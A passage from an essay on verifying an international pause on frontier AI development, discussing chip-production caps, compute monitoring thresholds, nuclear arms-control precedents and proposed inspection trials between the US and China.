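The window shrinks in Gan's model because computing power keeps growing. If an agreement also stopped that growth, a secret project would have no more chips in the third year than in the first. By Gan's equations, the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up, so in the main case the agreement could hold for the whole pause.

Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit chip production. One of them, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also gather chips in monitored facilities, monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors could enforce the production limit fairly well because secret factories for advanced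 chips are not feasible at present, but they could not reliably find every hidden group of 17 H100s. The draft therefore also restricts research, which brings back the problem of checking what people do in small experiments.

Hardware limits would do more economic harm than a pause in research, because companies need more chips to serve more customers. A production cap would hold back ordinary AI services as well as dangerous training. Each country would therefore gain less from the agreement and accept less monitoring. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors and stop expanding production while the United States had several times as much computing power. China would be unlikely to accept this unless the United States gave up some of its advantage.

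### What would test Sacks's claim

Nuclear verification was sometimes harder than Sacks's comparison suggests. In 1972 the two superpowers limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. American inspectors were not permanently stationed outside a Soviet missile factory until 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that political changes such as a new leader can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be willing to make a deal before the technical problems of enforcing it matter.

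The US government could test the technical part of Sacks's claim without China. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and exercises in which experts try to defeat the monitoring. The government could ask one team to hide a forbidden training run in an American data centre and another to find it, using only the access that a treaty would allow. Repeated trials would show how often the inspectors succeeded and how long they took. If they found fewer than a third of the runs within a year, the monitoring would not meet even Gan's lenient standard, and Sacks would have strong evidence for his claim. Searches for undeclared sites would need separate trials.

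A test with China could start with a few data centres on each side. Each government would declare the chips there, and the other would compare the declaration with sales records, satellite images and power readings, then send inspectors. The test would show whether Beijing would let foreigners check anything, though it would not rule out hidden sites elsewhere. If American trials succeeded and China still refused, verification would be failing for political reasons, which better equipment could not fix.
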